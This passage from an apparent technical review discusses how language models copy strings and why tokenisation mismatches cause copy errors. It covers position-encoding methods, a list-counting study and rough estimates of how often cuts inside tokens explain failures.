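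Wen and colleagues' 2D-RoPE represents each token's position as a row, which increases at each line break, and a column, which counts tokens within the line. If the source and the copy are on consecutive lines, the model can copy by attending to the same column one row up, or to a position at a fixed distance from it. With 2D-RoPE, a one-layer model trained on strings of up to 100 symbols copied strings up to 1,000 times as long.

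Guo and colleagues instead record each token's distance from a marker as its remainders after division by several small primes. Together, the remainders identify any distance below the product of the primes. Their trained models copied almost perfectly up to a length of about 5,005, the product of 5, 7, 11 and 13, but accuracy on random strings dropped sharply just beyond that length.

Both position methods count tokens rather than letters. In the invented vocabulary, "ban␣fan" has four tokens (ban, ␣, f, an), but "Ban␣fan" has five (B, an, ␣, f, an). Every token after "Ban" is therefore one place later in the copy than in the source. A model that relied only on position would then attend to the wrong token for the rest of the line. These designs should handle repetition well but could be more sensitive to token mismatches than ordinary models, which can use the surrounding text to recover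 the right position.

### More tokens are not always harder

If small pieces were a problem in themselves, strings that split into more tokens should cause more errors. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested this on counting rather than copying. The researchers gave seven instruction-tuned models the same 1,300 prompts, which asked how many items were in lists of 3 to 15 items. Some lists contained common English words, and others contained random strings that took about four times as many tokens per item.

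Every model counted the random strings more accurately, with improvements ranging from 7 percentage points for Qwen 2.5 72B to 24 for a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Ait Hou and colleagues point out that the random strings were also more distinctive, which may have made them easier to tell apart. The result therefore shows only that extra tokens do not always make a task harder, not that they help.

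This result has limited bearing on copying. A model can count items without identifying their letters, and it writes only a number, so no mismatch between source and copy can arise. The result fits the earlier finding that models can often read finely split text, but it doesn't show whether they can finish a broken token.

One of their methods could help in studying copy errors, though. When a model miscounted, a simple classifier could still recover the correct count from the model's internal vectors 85% to 96% of the time. Applied at a forced cut, the same technique could show whether the model has identified the missing letter but fails to write it.

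### The share of errors due to token boundaries

None of these five studies was designed to measure what share of copy errors comes from token boundaries. Their tests mostly use the same tokens in the source and the copy, so they show that serious copy errors also have other causes. The tests also oversample difficult strings, so their error rates are a poor estimate of the rates in everyday use.

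Xu and colleagues measured failure rates with and without a cut inside the prompt's last token. Comparing the two rates gives a rough estimate of the share of failures on cut prompts that the cut causes. For Qwen3-32B, that share is about 93% in Chinese, 87% in German and 88% in code.

The BART experiments by Sun and colleagues give the closest figures for mismatches between two canonical forms. Matching the answer's tokens to the passage's recovered 8% of the missing F1 score on SQuAD, 4% on TriviaQA and 2% on NewsQA. Much of the missing score must come from choosing the wrong answer, so these percentages are not shares of copying errors. The experiments also used an older, fine-tuned model.

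The share of copy failures caused by harmful cuts depends mostly on how often copies start at one. Suppose other causes make 5% of all copies fail, and a cut raises the failure rate by 80 percentage points. Cuts then cause about 14% of all failures if 1% of copies start at one, and about 62% if 10% do. Forced cuts should cause almost none of the failures in ordinary chats, but they could cause most of them in a code editor that does not repair the prompt. Measuring the share for a particular product would require a sample of its real prompts and the token IDs its model received.
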